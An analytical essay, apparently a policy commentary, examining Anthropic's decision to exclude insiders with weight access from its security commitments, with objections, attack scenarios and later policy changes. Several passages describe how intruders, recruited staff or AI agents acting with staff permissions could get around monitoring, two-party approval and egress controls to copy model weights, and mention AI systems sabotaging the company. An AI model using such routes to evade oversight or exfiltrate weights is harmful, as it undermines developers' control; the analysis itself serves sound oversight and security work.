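Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog on the last page of version 2.2. The harm it was concerned about at the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, requires large numbers of people to have a model without safeguards. Anthropic judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It uses that term for a technique that gets around a model's safeguards and extracts detailed answers to most questions in a subject. Anthropic added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so these employees did not significantly affect the risk.

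The comparison between universal jailbreaks and weight theft is reasonable, though limited. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day on Anthropic's own machines. A thief needs costly hardware to run the weights. A company or government that buys a stolen copy also has good reason to keep it private, because the copy is worth less once everyone has it.

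Greenblatt objects that the thief doesn't need to be interested in weapons. As models become more valuable, more people will want to steal them for other reasons, and a copy stolen for profit could still spread widely. The danger would grow over time because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Anthropic also couldn't update a stolen copy to block jailbreaks it learns of, as it can with its own copies.

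A rough calculation with invented figures shows that whether jailbreaks or weight theft lead to more unguarded use can depend on how often stolen copies spread. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that a universal jailbreak becomes public, and that 10,000 people use it for ten days before Anthropic blocks it. That averages 30,000 person-days of unguarded use a year. Suppose also a 1 percent chance each year that an employee steals the weights, and that one stolen copy in ten becomes freely available, after which 100,000 people use it for a year. That averages 36,500 person-days, slightly more than the jailbreak total, even though a public leak is 300 times less likely than a public jailbreak. If only one stolen copy in a hundred spreads, the average for theft falls to 3,650 and jailbreaks are the much larger problem.

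Anthropic did not estimate how likely a stolen copy is to spread. Its conclusion may well be right, since most buyers would want to keep the weights to themselves. But the security of a private copy would depend on its new owner, and someone could steal it again.

The comparison with jailbreaks also doesn't explain why Anthropic treated employees differently from other thieves. If jailbreaks make theft relatively unimportant, that applies equally to theft by criminals and terrorists, yet Anthropic kept both groups in scope. Its case for excluding employees with weight access therefore depends mainly on its claim that there are few of them.

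Anthropic gave no number to support that claim. A group can be small compared with the company and still pose a real risk. In the earlier example, 200 people each had a 0.1 percent chance of attempting a theft in a given year, so the chance of at least one attempt that year was 18 percent. The claim also fits poorly with the definition, which Greenblatt says could include much of the technical staff. Anthropic's reason is weak if Greenblatt is right, but fairly strong if only a few dozen people can request access.

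Avoiding delays to research may be a better reason for the exclusion, although Anthropic did not mention it in the changelog. Strict protection against people who work with the weights could mean having a randomly chosen colleague inspect every command they run, or cutting off internet access in the office, which would slow research considerably. The Anthropic employee who defended the broad reading of "insider" argued that a formal requirement adds little because the company already has selfish reasons to vet the people with authorized access and keep their number down. Anthropic does have that incentive, but a fast-growing company also has a strong incentive to give new researchers the access they need.

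Greenblatt was himself "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security matters little at the weapons threshold. The exclusion seems defensible for this threat on the evidence available in May 2025, but Anthropic's published argument for it is incomplete because it omits the number of people excluded and any estimate of how likely a stolen copy is to spread.

### Automated research and the comparison with sabotage

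For the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns automated research, Anthropic's reason was that the threats "generally do not depend on model weight theft". It was concerned that AI systems working inside the company would sabotage the company on their own initiative. Anthropic also had to explain how it had reduced the risk of models past this threshold pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

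Greenblatt objected that a model of this kind would be dangerous in other hands even if it never sabotaged anyone. It would work faster and more cheaply than a human researcher and do some tasks better. A hostile or less careful organization that obtained a copy could use it to speed up its own AI research. He guessed that a model just past the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast.

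The standard also had to protect more capable models than that, because it applied until a model reached the next threshold. For AI research, this was AI R&D-5, which Anthropic defined as compressing two years of average progress into one. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, growth in computing power had contributed a factor of about 4.2 a year, better algorithms 2.8 and improvements after training 3, which multiply to about 35. Two years of such progress is 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

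A model could be extremely valuable to a rival even if it fell well short of causing a thousandfold advance in a year. Greenblatt thought Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until AI was making research about five times as fast, and possibly later if measurements lagged. Until then, employees with weight access would remain out of scope. He suggested that AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

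The harm from a theft depends on what the thief already has. A leading competitor with a similar model would gain little from a copy of Anthropic's. Greenblatt considered OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 bar, so several companies may have had similar models in 2025. An organization further behind would gain more, but it might lack the computing power to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments.

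Another objection is that protecting Anthropic's weights achieves little if a less secure company will soon train or release something equally capable. Greenblatt's answer was that the policy was supposed to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed similar rules. On that view, Anthropic can't justify a weak rule by pointing to others' weaker ones. Anthropic did reserve the right to lower its requirements if another developer's recklessness made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small, but it promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. It did not invoke this clause in May 2025.

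Anthropic's focus on sabotage is also a weak reason for relaxing protection against insiders. An AI agent that can run code on the systems holding the weights has much the same access as a sophisticated insider. Second approvals, narrow permissions and limits on outbound data would make it harder for either to misuse that access. If AI sabotage is the main threat at this threshold, there is more reason to require that these controls work against someone with access.

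This objection seems stronger than the one about weapons, but it concerned future models. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because of weapons risks. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold either, although it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 replaced the policy two weeks later.

### Whether Anthropic met the earlier standard

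Anthropic called its activation of ASL-3 a precaution, but versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy both required it to meet the ASL-3 standard or use equivalent interim measures, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose isolated network.

Greenblatt inferred that Anthropic may have broken its own policy before it changed the footnote. He asked why the company would change the earlier wording if its security already met it. If its security did not meet that wording when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, he reasoned, the company was out of compliance until May 14 unless it had adequate interim measures in place.

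He allowed three explanations under which Anthropic would have complied:

- Anthropic had measures that met the earlier standard for a while but were too costly to keep. It might, for example, have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new wording took effect.
- A last-minute security assessment found a weakness, and Anthropic used temporary measures until it changed the policy.
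- Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after May 14, so the earlier wording never applied to the model.

Greenblatt hoped the last of these was wrong, since it would mean Anthropic made the decision in the final eight days before release. He thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its evaluations until it could lower the standard.

Another possibility is that Anthropic had fairly good protection against insiders but no convincing way to show that it had mitigated "most insider risk". The company had to document its safeguards and make an affirmative case that they met the standard. Someone drafting that case in May 2025 would have noticed the lack of evidence and might have asked for wording the company could support. Anthropic would then have been missing mainly evidence, but it would still have failed to meet the standard as written because it could not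 demonstrate compliance.

The timing looks more suspicious if compliant companies rarely loosen such a rule just before a release. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider initially saw a 20 percent chance that Anthropic was falling short, and that a company that falls short has a 60 percent chance of loosening its rule just before a release. If a compliant company has only a 10 percent chance of doing so, the change should raise the outsider's estimate to 60 percent. If a compliant company has a 40 percent chance, because a coming release prompts it to review its wording, the estimate should rise only to about 27 percent. In both cases the timing is evidence of a problem, but far from proof.

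Anthropic began implementing ASL-3 before it had a model that needed it, expecting that later models might. This early start makes it less likely that the company was entirely unprepared in May 2025, but it doesn't show that the work on insiders was finished.

Anthropic has not said, in either the changelog or the version history on its website, whether its security met the earlier wording before May 14. It has admitted smaller lapses on the same site. In October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. The lack of a similar admission about insiders is mildly reassuring only if Anthropic checked whether it had met the earlier wording and would have disclosed a failure.

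Anthropic responded to a related complaint about changes to its policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for dropping a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson disputed the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, and pointed to its process for changing them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up as an outside check.

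This process prevents one executive from rewriting the policy alone. But the two officials who propose changes also decide whether the company has met the standard, so they can respond to a shortfall either by improving security or by proposing an easier standard. The board can refuse the change, and the Trust can object. Outsiders learn the result and a short explanation, but not whether anyone asked if the company already met the standard.

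Obsolete argued that a company should distinguish clearly between clarifying a commitment and retreating from it. Anthropic's May 14 entry partly met that test. It stated that the update excluded more insiders and quoted the earlier exclusion, but it understated the change by calling it a "minor revision" when it may have removed hundreds of people from the standard. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had lowered the bar "quietly", but he also credited it with publishing the change, the explanation and a marked-up comparison.

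### What employees can judge for themselves

One of Greenblatt's objections is that the new wording makes it harder for Anthropic's own employees to judge whether the company is following its security policy. An engineer who understands security can assess the company's defenses by working out how they would steal the weights. If it would be easy, the defenses are poor, and under the earlier wording the engineer had reason to think that the company was breaking its policy. The new wording doesn't cover theft by that employee, so the same weakness may be consistent with the policy.

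The exclusion could weaken an important internal check. Anthropic promised to track and investigate reports of noncompliance, protect those who made them from retaliation, and update the board on substantial cases. It also promised ways for staff to raise other concerns, including about overall risk, but did not make the same commitments for those. An engineer with weight access can still report an easy route to the weights, but it is harder to present that route as a breach the company has to correct.

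Employees without weight access remain in scope, so they can still ask the question about themselves. But they know less about the systems that hold the weights and are less likely to notice a weakness there. The standard no longer covers most of the people best placed to judge the defenses.

The exclusion also makes some claims about protection against outsiders harder to assess. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime without being protected against employees with access, because hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use its permissions.

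Outside scrutiny of such changes is limited too. Greenblatt said that this sort of criticism takes a lot of time, and that he had not published some of his concerns about AI companies for that reason. The number of public objections to a policy change is therefore a poor measure of how many problems informed people see in it. The third-party review that Anthropic planned to commission about once a year would not have provided this scrutiny, because under the policy it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

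### How much was at stake in 2025

Greenblatt thought that a temporary period of weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was not a very big deal, and that the weapons threshold was supposed to include a margin of caution. He worried more that the same habits would continue once models became far more dangerous.

He guessed that if all current models had no safeguards, they would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year. This figure might reflect a small chance of a very deadly attack rather than a steady toll. It is small only compared with the risk of human extinction, which was his main concern. Because it assumes no safeguards, it is little guide to the effect of excluding some insiders from one company's standard. If the exclusion raised the risk by a thousandth of that amount, it would cause 50 expected deaths a year, but nobody has published an estimate of the actual effect.

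He also thought other AI companies' security commitments were worse. Because Anthropic had named the attackers it meant to stop, critics could compare one version of its policy with the next. A developer that promises only "strong security" can weaken its protection without changing its written commitment. Criticism therefore tends to fall on companies that make precise commitments, which could discourage others from making them. The Anthropic employee who debated the meaning of "insider" concluded that so much detail in the policy was probably a mistake, because the company couldn't know in advance which measures would matter most.

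That may be true of detailed lists of controls, but it is less convincing for the scope of a claim, since protection against "most attackers" means little unless the developer says which attackers it covers.

### What METR's staff could check

For more than a year after the change, outsiders had little besides Anthropic's own documents to help them settle these questions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to what Anthropic employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

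This arrangement could resolve much of the dispute if METR's staff can see security records and choose to examine them.

| Question | What Anthropic has published | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did the exclusion cover? | "Relatively small number of employees", with no figure | Access permissions from May 2025 and the rules on who could request access |
| When did Anthropic decide that Opus 4 needed ASL-3? | The announcement of May 22 | The dated capability report and the record of the decision |
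| Did its security meet the earlier wording? | No direct answer | Security tests and drafts of the safeguards report from before May 14 |
| Why did it change the footnote then? | The reasons in the changelog | Internal discussions and interviews with the people involved |

The question about numbers is probably the easiest to answer, because a current count would be useful even if the 2025 records are incomplete. The question about compliance is harder, because METR's staff arrived 17 months after the change and would need records showing what the company knew at the time.

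METR's staff may need more than employee-like access for this work, because Anthropic's employees don't all see the same things. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff. Whether METR's staff can see the full security sections matters more than whether their access resembles a typical employee's.

METR would also need to use its access for this purpose. It specializes in testing what AI systems can do and how they behave, which is different from auditing a company's permissions. It has some relevant experience, because one of its staff had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. But a report on agents would not show how many people can request the weights or how easily they could take a copy.

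Readers outside Anthropic still depend on what METR publishes because they can't inspect the access records, and a redaction could remove the number they most want to know. But METR could publish its conclusions without the sensitive details. For instance, it could say that the excluded group is smaller than 100 people, or say whether Anthropic's security met the version 2.1 wording on the day Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

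## Stolen credentials, recruited staff and contractors

Anthropic excluded employees with weight access from its standard but still claimed to be highly protected against organized criminals. That claim is consistent with the exclusion only if criminals can't easily obtain those employees' access. A criminal group can try to obtain it by breaking into an employee's account, by bribing or threatening the employee, or by getting someone hired at a contractor.

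### The stolen-account argument

Ryan Greenblatt made a brief version of this argument in May 2025. In full, it has four steps:

1. Organized cybercrime groups are in scope, so the developer claims to be highly protected against them.
2. These groups often break in through an employee's account or device.
3. With an engineer's account, they can do much of what the engineer can do, including requesting access to the weights.
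4. The developer is therefore highly protected against these groups only if it is highly protected against someone with an engineer's level of access.

If the argument is sound, excluding engineers gains the developer very little, because it still needs nearly the same defenses to stop criminals.

The first step comes directly from Anthropic's policy. For the second, Anthropic's May 2025 report names compromising employee devices as a main route of attack, with malware, phishing and stolen laptops as examples, but doesn't estimate how often criminals use it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company has seen attackers use customers' compromised accounts or API keys against those customers' own systems. Attackers clearly use this method, although those accounts did not belong to Anthropic's staff.

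A break-in is less likely to give criminals a useful account if fewer employees can request the weights. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom can request the weights, and criminals take over three accounts at random. The chance that at least one of those accounts can request the weights is about 49 percent (1 − 0.8^3). If only 20 employees can request them, the chance is about 6 percent. Criminals who choose their targets by job title will do better than this, but limiting access still helps against outsiders as well as employees.

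### What a stolen account lacks

The usual reply is to dispute the third step. An intruder with an engineer's account lacks the engineer's hardware key, knowledge and relationships with colleagues, and two-party control means a colleague still has to approve the request.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes several controls that support this reply. Each hardware key works only with specific web domains, so a fake login page can't capture a login that works on the real one. Systems that contain weights require an approved device and reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. This is meant to make a stolen session token (the credential that keeps a user logged in) useless on an attacker's own machines.

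Requiring privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour limits what an intruder can do with a token that gets past these checks. A token stolen at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes left. At 10 megabytes a second, an intruder could copy 18 gigabytes in that time, or less than 2 percent of a terabyte.

An intruder also has to find the weights and write a convincing request for them. Searching is risky, because Anthropic's October 2024 plans included planting fake model weights as decoys. If a colleague phoned the engineer to check an odd request, the call would expose the intruder, but a reply in the company chat might reach the intruder instead.

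The reply is much weaker if the intruder controls the engineer's own laptop.

| Obstacle | Intruder has the password | Intruder has a session token | Intruder controls the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Blocks the login | No obstacle until the session expires | The engineer uses the key as normal |
| Approved device | Blocks the login | May block use elsewhere | No obstacle |
| Approved network location | Blocks sensitive operations | Blocks sensitive operations | Usually no obstacle |
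| Second person's approval | Still needed | Still needed, unless already granted | Still needed, unless already granted |

Malware on an engineer's laptop runs on an approved device, usually on an approved network. When the engineer logs in again each hour, the intruder's access continues too. If the engineer requests the weights for a real task and a colleague correctly approves, the intruder can use the same session to copy them. The engineer thus supplies the knowledge and trust that the intruder lacked. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte would take about three and a half eight-hour working days.

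Keeping malware off laptops is therefore essential. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. In May 2025, it wrote that this control and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware", which leaves open how well they would work against a well-funded criminal group.

Once an intruder is inside an approved session, the main defenses are monitoring and egress limits. If Anthropic's egress limits became as strict as it hoped in May 2025, they would also stop most engineers from sending out a copy of the weights. The company would have much less reason to exclude those engineers from its claim to protect the weights.

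An intruder using an engineer's stolen account is in some respects more dangerous than a dishonest engineer. The logs record the engineer's name, so a criminal in another country has little fear of losing a job or going to prison. A skilled group might also take over two accounts and use one to approve the other's request, whereas a dishonest engineer has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Controls that protect against employees therefore may not stop hackers who use their accounts.

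A claim to protect model weights can exclude insiders and still hold against outsiders, but only if the developer shows that criminals are unlikely to take over the laptop of someone with approved access, or that it would catch them before they had copied all the weights. Anthropic has to show one of these because, as it acknowledged in February 2026, defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

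A developer could check this premise by running the same dummy-file test it would use to measure its egress limits, but starting with the testers in control of an engineer's laptop during an approved session. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks, but neither its May 2025 report nor the weight-security appendix of its February 2026 report gives the result of such a test.

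### Bribed and coerced staff

A bribed or threatened engineer already has the hardware key, approved laptop, knowledge and trust of colleagues, so most of the obstacles facing someone with a stolen account don't apply. Requiring a second person's approval still helps, but only if that person refuses a request that may look entirely normal.

Anthropic's May 2025 report lists "coercing employees to assist in attacks" as an attack route, alongside office break-ins and hidden surveillance devices. It does not mention bribery, and it treats employees with weight access as out of scope.

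These statements are consistent when the coerced employee has no access to the weights. Criminals might force a receptionist to open a door or a salesperson to hand over a laptop. The criminals and the employee are both in scope, so the claim covers the attack. Anthropic may have had such cases in mind, since it listed coercion among physical attacks.

They are much harder to reconcile when criminals threaten an engineer who can request the weights. If scope depends on who is behind the theft, the claim covers this attack because the criminals are in scope. Anthropic would then need controls that stop an engineer from misusing approved access. These controls would work about as well against an engineer acting alone, so the exclusion would have little practical effect.

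If scope depends instead on whose access the thieves use, the claim doesn't cover the attack. This reading fits the policy's footnote better, because Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access and not their motives. But "highly protected against organized cybercrime" then has a large unstated exception for groups that recruit someone with weight access. Anthropic was clearer about governments, since its policy names "insider compromise" as a method of the state programs it excludes. Because the policy has no similar wording for criminals, a reader could reasonably conclude that the claim covered recruitment by them.

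Bribery and coercion call for somewhat different defenses. A bribed employee wants to hide the theft, but a coerced one may want the company to notice. A developer could therefore give staff a duress signal, such as a phrase in an access request that quietly alerts security and delays approval. Two-party control also gives employees some protection, because criminals gain less by threatening someone who can't deliver the weights alone. This deterrent works only if the criminals know about the rule and believe the company enforces it.

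Employees who refuse an offer can also stop a recruitment attempt by reporting it. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included teaching staff about insider risk and encouraging them to report it. Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time and the operation fails as soon as anyone reports it. The chance of finding one recruit before a report is the acceptance rate, say 2 percent, divided by the sum of the acceptance and reporting rates. If the theft needs two recruits, the chance of finding both is the square of that number.

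| Share of approached employees who report it | Recruiter finds one person first | Recruiter finds two people first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 17% | 2.8% |

These rates are invented, and the calculation is probably too favorable to the developer. A skilled recruiter would choose people who seem likely to accept and might begin with a harmless offer of consulting work, which gives an honest employee nothing to report. Still, the example shows that a developer can reduce the risk from excluded employees without identifying the dishonest ones.

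As other defenses improve, attackers may have more reason to recruit the employees whom the claim excludes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes easier routes to its models' abilities. It is checking customers more strictly and making it harder to train a rival model on its models' answers. More secure laptops and logins could have a similar effect, because criminals who can't break into an account have more reason to pay its owner.

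### Contractors and partners' staff

Criminals might not need to recruit anyone if they can get one of their own people hired. The Next Web reported that Anthropic, in a footnote to its August report, acknowledged that an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of its data-labelling vendors before April 2026. Those jobs let people use models but didn't give them access to weights, and the contractors who misused an API key that spring took no weights. Whether workers like these count as insiders still affects the scope of a developer's claim to protect its weights.

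A broad meaning of "insider" strengthens Anthropic's claim by extending it to a vendor's data labellers, who would be basic insiders. It also weakens the claim by excluding a cloud company's engineers who can reach the weights, since they would be sophisticated insiders.

Oliver Habryka and an Anthropic employee whom he calls Holden argued about who counts as an insider in November 2025, in the discussion under *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Habryka took "insiders" to mean "employees or at most contractors of Anthropic", while Holden took it to mean people with authorized access, whoever employs them.

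Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better, because the footnote on basic and sophisticated insiders explains the words "internal employees". He had also discussed the issue with between five and 15 people, many with some security background, and concluded that Holden's reading was unusual. He argued that Holden's reading was absurd because it would let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive, accept a promise not to use them, and remain within its policy, since that executive would now be an insider.

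Ordinary security usage supports Holden's reading. He cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this and other US government definitions, which generally depend on authorized access to information, buildings, networks or other resources. Some explicitly cover contractors. Holden also thought the category made sense because people with authorized access are hard to stop for similar reasons, whoever employs them. RAND's usage is ambiguous. Someone in the discussion found that its 2024 report gives company employees as an example of insider threats, so others could also count, but that it almost always mentions only employees.

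The government definitions serve a different purpose, however. A broad definition makes an agency watch more people, but it lets a developer that excludes insiders promise less. Many of the official definitions also include harm that a person causes unwittingly, which could cover an engineer who is tricked into installing malware. If Anthropic's exclusion covered such cases, it would remove many stolen-account attacks from scope and leave little of the claim about organized crime. Anthropic presumably did not intend this, but its policy did not rule it out.

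Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "access". The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought this would include data center executives and anyone who could walk up to the machines. Holden had been thinking of authorized access to the weights and, even after asking around, did not know why the policy was worded differently.

| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's employees and contractors | Insiders are people with authorized access |
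|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Contractor working at Anthropic who can request the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud company engineer authorized to reach the weights | In scope if working for a listed group, such as a corporate espionage team | Excluded |
| Cloud company technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to reach the weights | In scope if working for a listed group | In scope, according to Holden |
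| Data labeller at a vendor, with no weight access | Unclear | In scope as a basic insider |

Habryka was about 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading, but Holden remained unconvinced. Holden's category is a reasonable way to organize security work, but a public claim should use words as its readers will understand them. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the companies that supply computing power, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition.

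Anthropic's later documents only partly clarify who counts as an insider. Its February 2026 Risk Report still does not define the term, and it describes the excluded group in two ways. One passage refers to insiders with "persistent access" to systems that process weights, while another adds those who can request time-limited access. The second group could be much larger at a company where access to the weights normally expires. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy referred to "malicious employees and other insiders" and recommended that developers of very capable models restrict what employees and contractors can do, up to and including the chief executive. The phrase "other insiders" implies that employees are only one kind of insider, but the policy doesn't specify whether partners' staff are another.

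### AI agents with staff permissions

AI agents can also act with the permissions of the employees who run them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy counts "humans as well as AI systems themselves" as insiders. But most official US definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", so Pistillo and colleagues warn that government programs against insider threats may overlook AI agents. They call the risk from these agents "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff, because an agent can misuse authorized access deliberately or by mistake. This overstates the similarity, since nobody can bribe an agent with money or threaten its family, and a developer can record everything it does. However, an outsider who manipulates an agent's instructions may be able to use its permissions much like those of a stolen account. A developer that excludes people with weight access from its security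 claim should therefore specify whether it also excludes the agents working for them.

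## What developers and laws now say about insiders

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) the list of attackers its security had to stop. It still excludes insiders with weight access from its security claims, but now does so in its Risk Reports, which describe its current protections. The RSP, however, recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger protection against insiders. Other large developers have written less about threats from their own staff, though new laws in the EU and California require them to address these threats, and a New York law soon will.

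### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps this structure.

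| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including with stolen weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-funded groups, with security probably near RAND's SL4 |
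| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Security research projects and much wider internal monitoring | The same argument for groups backed by leading states, plus protection against insiders with the most access |

The first recommendation depends on who ends up using a stolen copy, not on who stole it. An engineer who sold the weights to a small extremist group could therefore defeat the argument, even though ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by that engineer. The only precautions Anthropic suggests at this level, such as central control of outside applications and software updates, are against "opportunistic theft" and would do little to stop someone who already has approved access. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

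For models that could help develop new types of weapons, Anthropic's plan still sets a minimum of ASL-3, which is well short of what the company advises. Anthropic could therefore follow its plan exactly without making any claim about theft by its engineers.

Earlier versions of the policy had more force because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell short. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. In April, Anthropic added that it may consider pausing even when the policy doesn't require it, but the decision is still Anthropic's.

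Under the new policy, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the description or disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Anthropic could therefore weaken two-party control without breaking the policy, but it would have to disclose the change if it was noteworthy.

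### Protection from insiders "with maximal levels of access"

For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their models would give little help in causing a catastrophe, even to malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access". This goes beyond a weight-protection claim, because an insider can do harm without taking the weights. Engineers may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, or may be able to retrain a model to remove its refusals. An egress limit doesn't help in either case because the weights never leave the company.

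Anthropic expects that developers will need a usage policy for their own staff, enforced through strong internal compartments, controls or monitoring. These measures would have to restrict employees and contractors, including the most privileged technical staff and the chief executive.

Including the chief executive makes the recommendation much harder to meet. A second person's approval is a weak control if that person works for the requester, and a chief executive may be able to replace a head of security who refuses. A developer would need some controls that its chief executive cannot change alone, such as a rule that only the board can authorize certain exceptions.

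Anthropic's governance rules don't yet separate the people who judge a safety argument from the people it is about. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment is adequate. If Anthropic argued that its chief executive could not misuse a model, the chief executive would be one of the two people judging that argument. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

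If an employee reports that the Responsible Scaling Officer breached the policy, at least one board member must receive the report. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

### When the recommendation would apply

The wording on insiders is the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4, but Anthropic has changed the threshold that triggers it. Under version 3.0, in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress could double for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

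In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement a year, so doubling the pace would require roughly an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year.

Anthropic also clarified in July that it would not count a case in which AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. That exclusion is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it is less suitable for deciding when to guard against insiders, because the value of stolen weights depends on what the model can do for the thief. A model that tripled a rival's research output would be just as valuable to the rival if a chip shortage had slowed Anthropic's own progress.

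In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold. A Benzinga story republished by Webull reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but, in its view, not twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

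Crossing the threshold would not by itself commit Anthropic to the insider recommendation. Anthropic has made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations, and delay development and deployment if necessary while it keeps a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
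- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither of the first two promises applies. The second also concerns overall risk, so Anthropic could offset weaker insider controls with stronger safeguards elsewhere. The third could still matter for insiders, because if a rival showed that researchers could work productively without being able to copy the weights, Anthropic would have to try to match it. But companies rarely publish enough about their security for others to compare it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

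### Which insiders the 2026 Risk Reports leave out

The February Risk Report covers "unsophisticated insiders" but still leaves out those who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic's reason for leaving them out has changed. In May 2025, it argued that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against such people. In February 2026, it wrote that protecting against them would take more investment in security than it had made.

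Both explanations can be true, since a company can lack a protection that it also doesn't need. If the company excludes these insiders because the danger is too small to matter, it should revisit the exclusion as models improve and the danger grows. But if it excludes them because it can't yet stop them, the exclusion may last long after the danger has grown, because improving models doesn't by itself improve security.

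The February report describes ASL-3 safeguards as aiming to resist both persistent misuse and attempts to steal weights, and it puts the same people out of scope for both. An engineer with persistent access who used a model for something dangerous inside the company would therefore be out of scope too. The insider recommendation in version 3.0, published the same month, was meant to address this kind of misuse, but only once models could automate research.

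According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's commentary, the weight-security appendix to Anthropic's August report again excluded sophisticated insiders, along with state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own security, but it can't inspect its competitors' access records. If it is right about them, the exclusion honestly describes an industry-wide weakness, but this doesn't show that the weakness is acceptable.

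The August appendix lists the same ten kinds of control as the February one. Anthropic may have strengthened them in between, as it did when it made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. But outsiders can't tell from the two lists whether an engineer with access would find it harder to take a copy of the weights in August than in February.

Anthropic also expects protecting weights to become harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and it expects attackers with more capable models to improve faster than defenses do. Each new provider also brings more potential insiders, because its technicians and administrators were not hired by Anthropic.

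An external reviewer could examine the parts of the appendix that Anthropic redacted. The policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Zvi writes that it did not for the August report.

### Models that never reach the public

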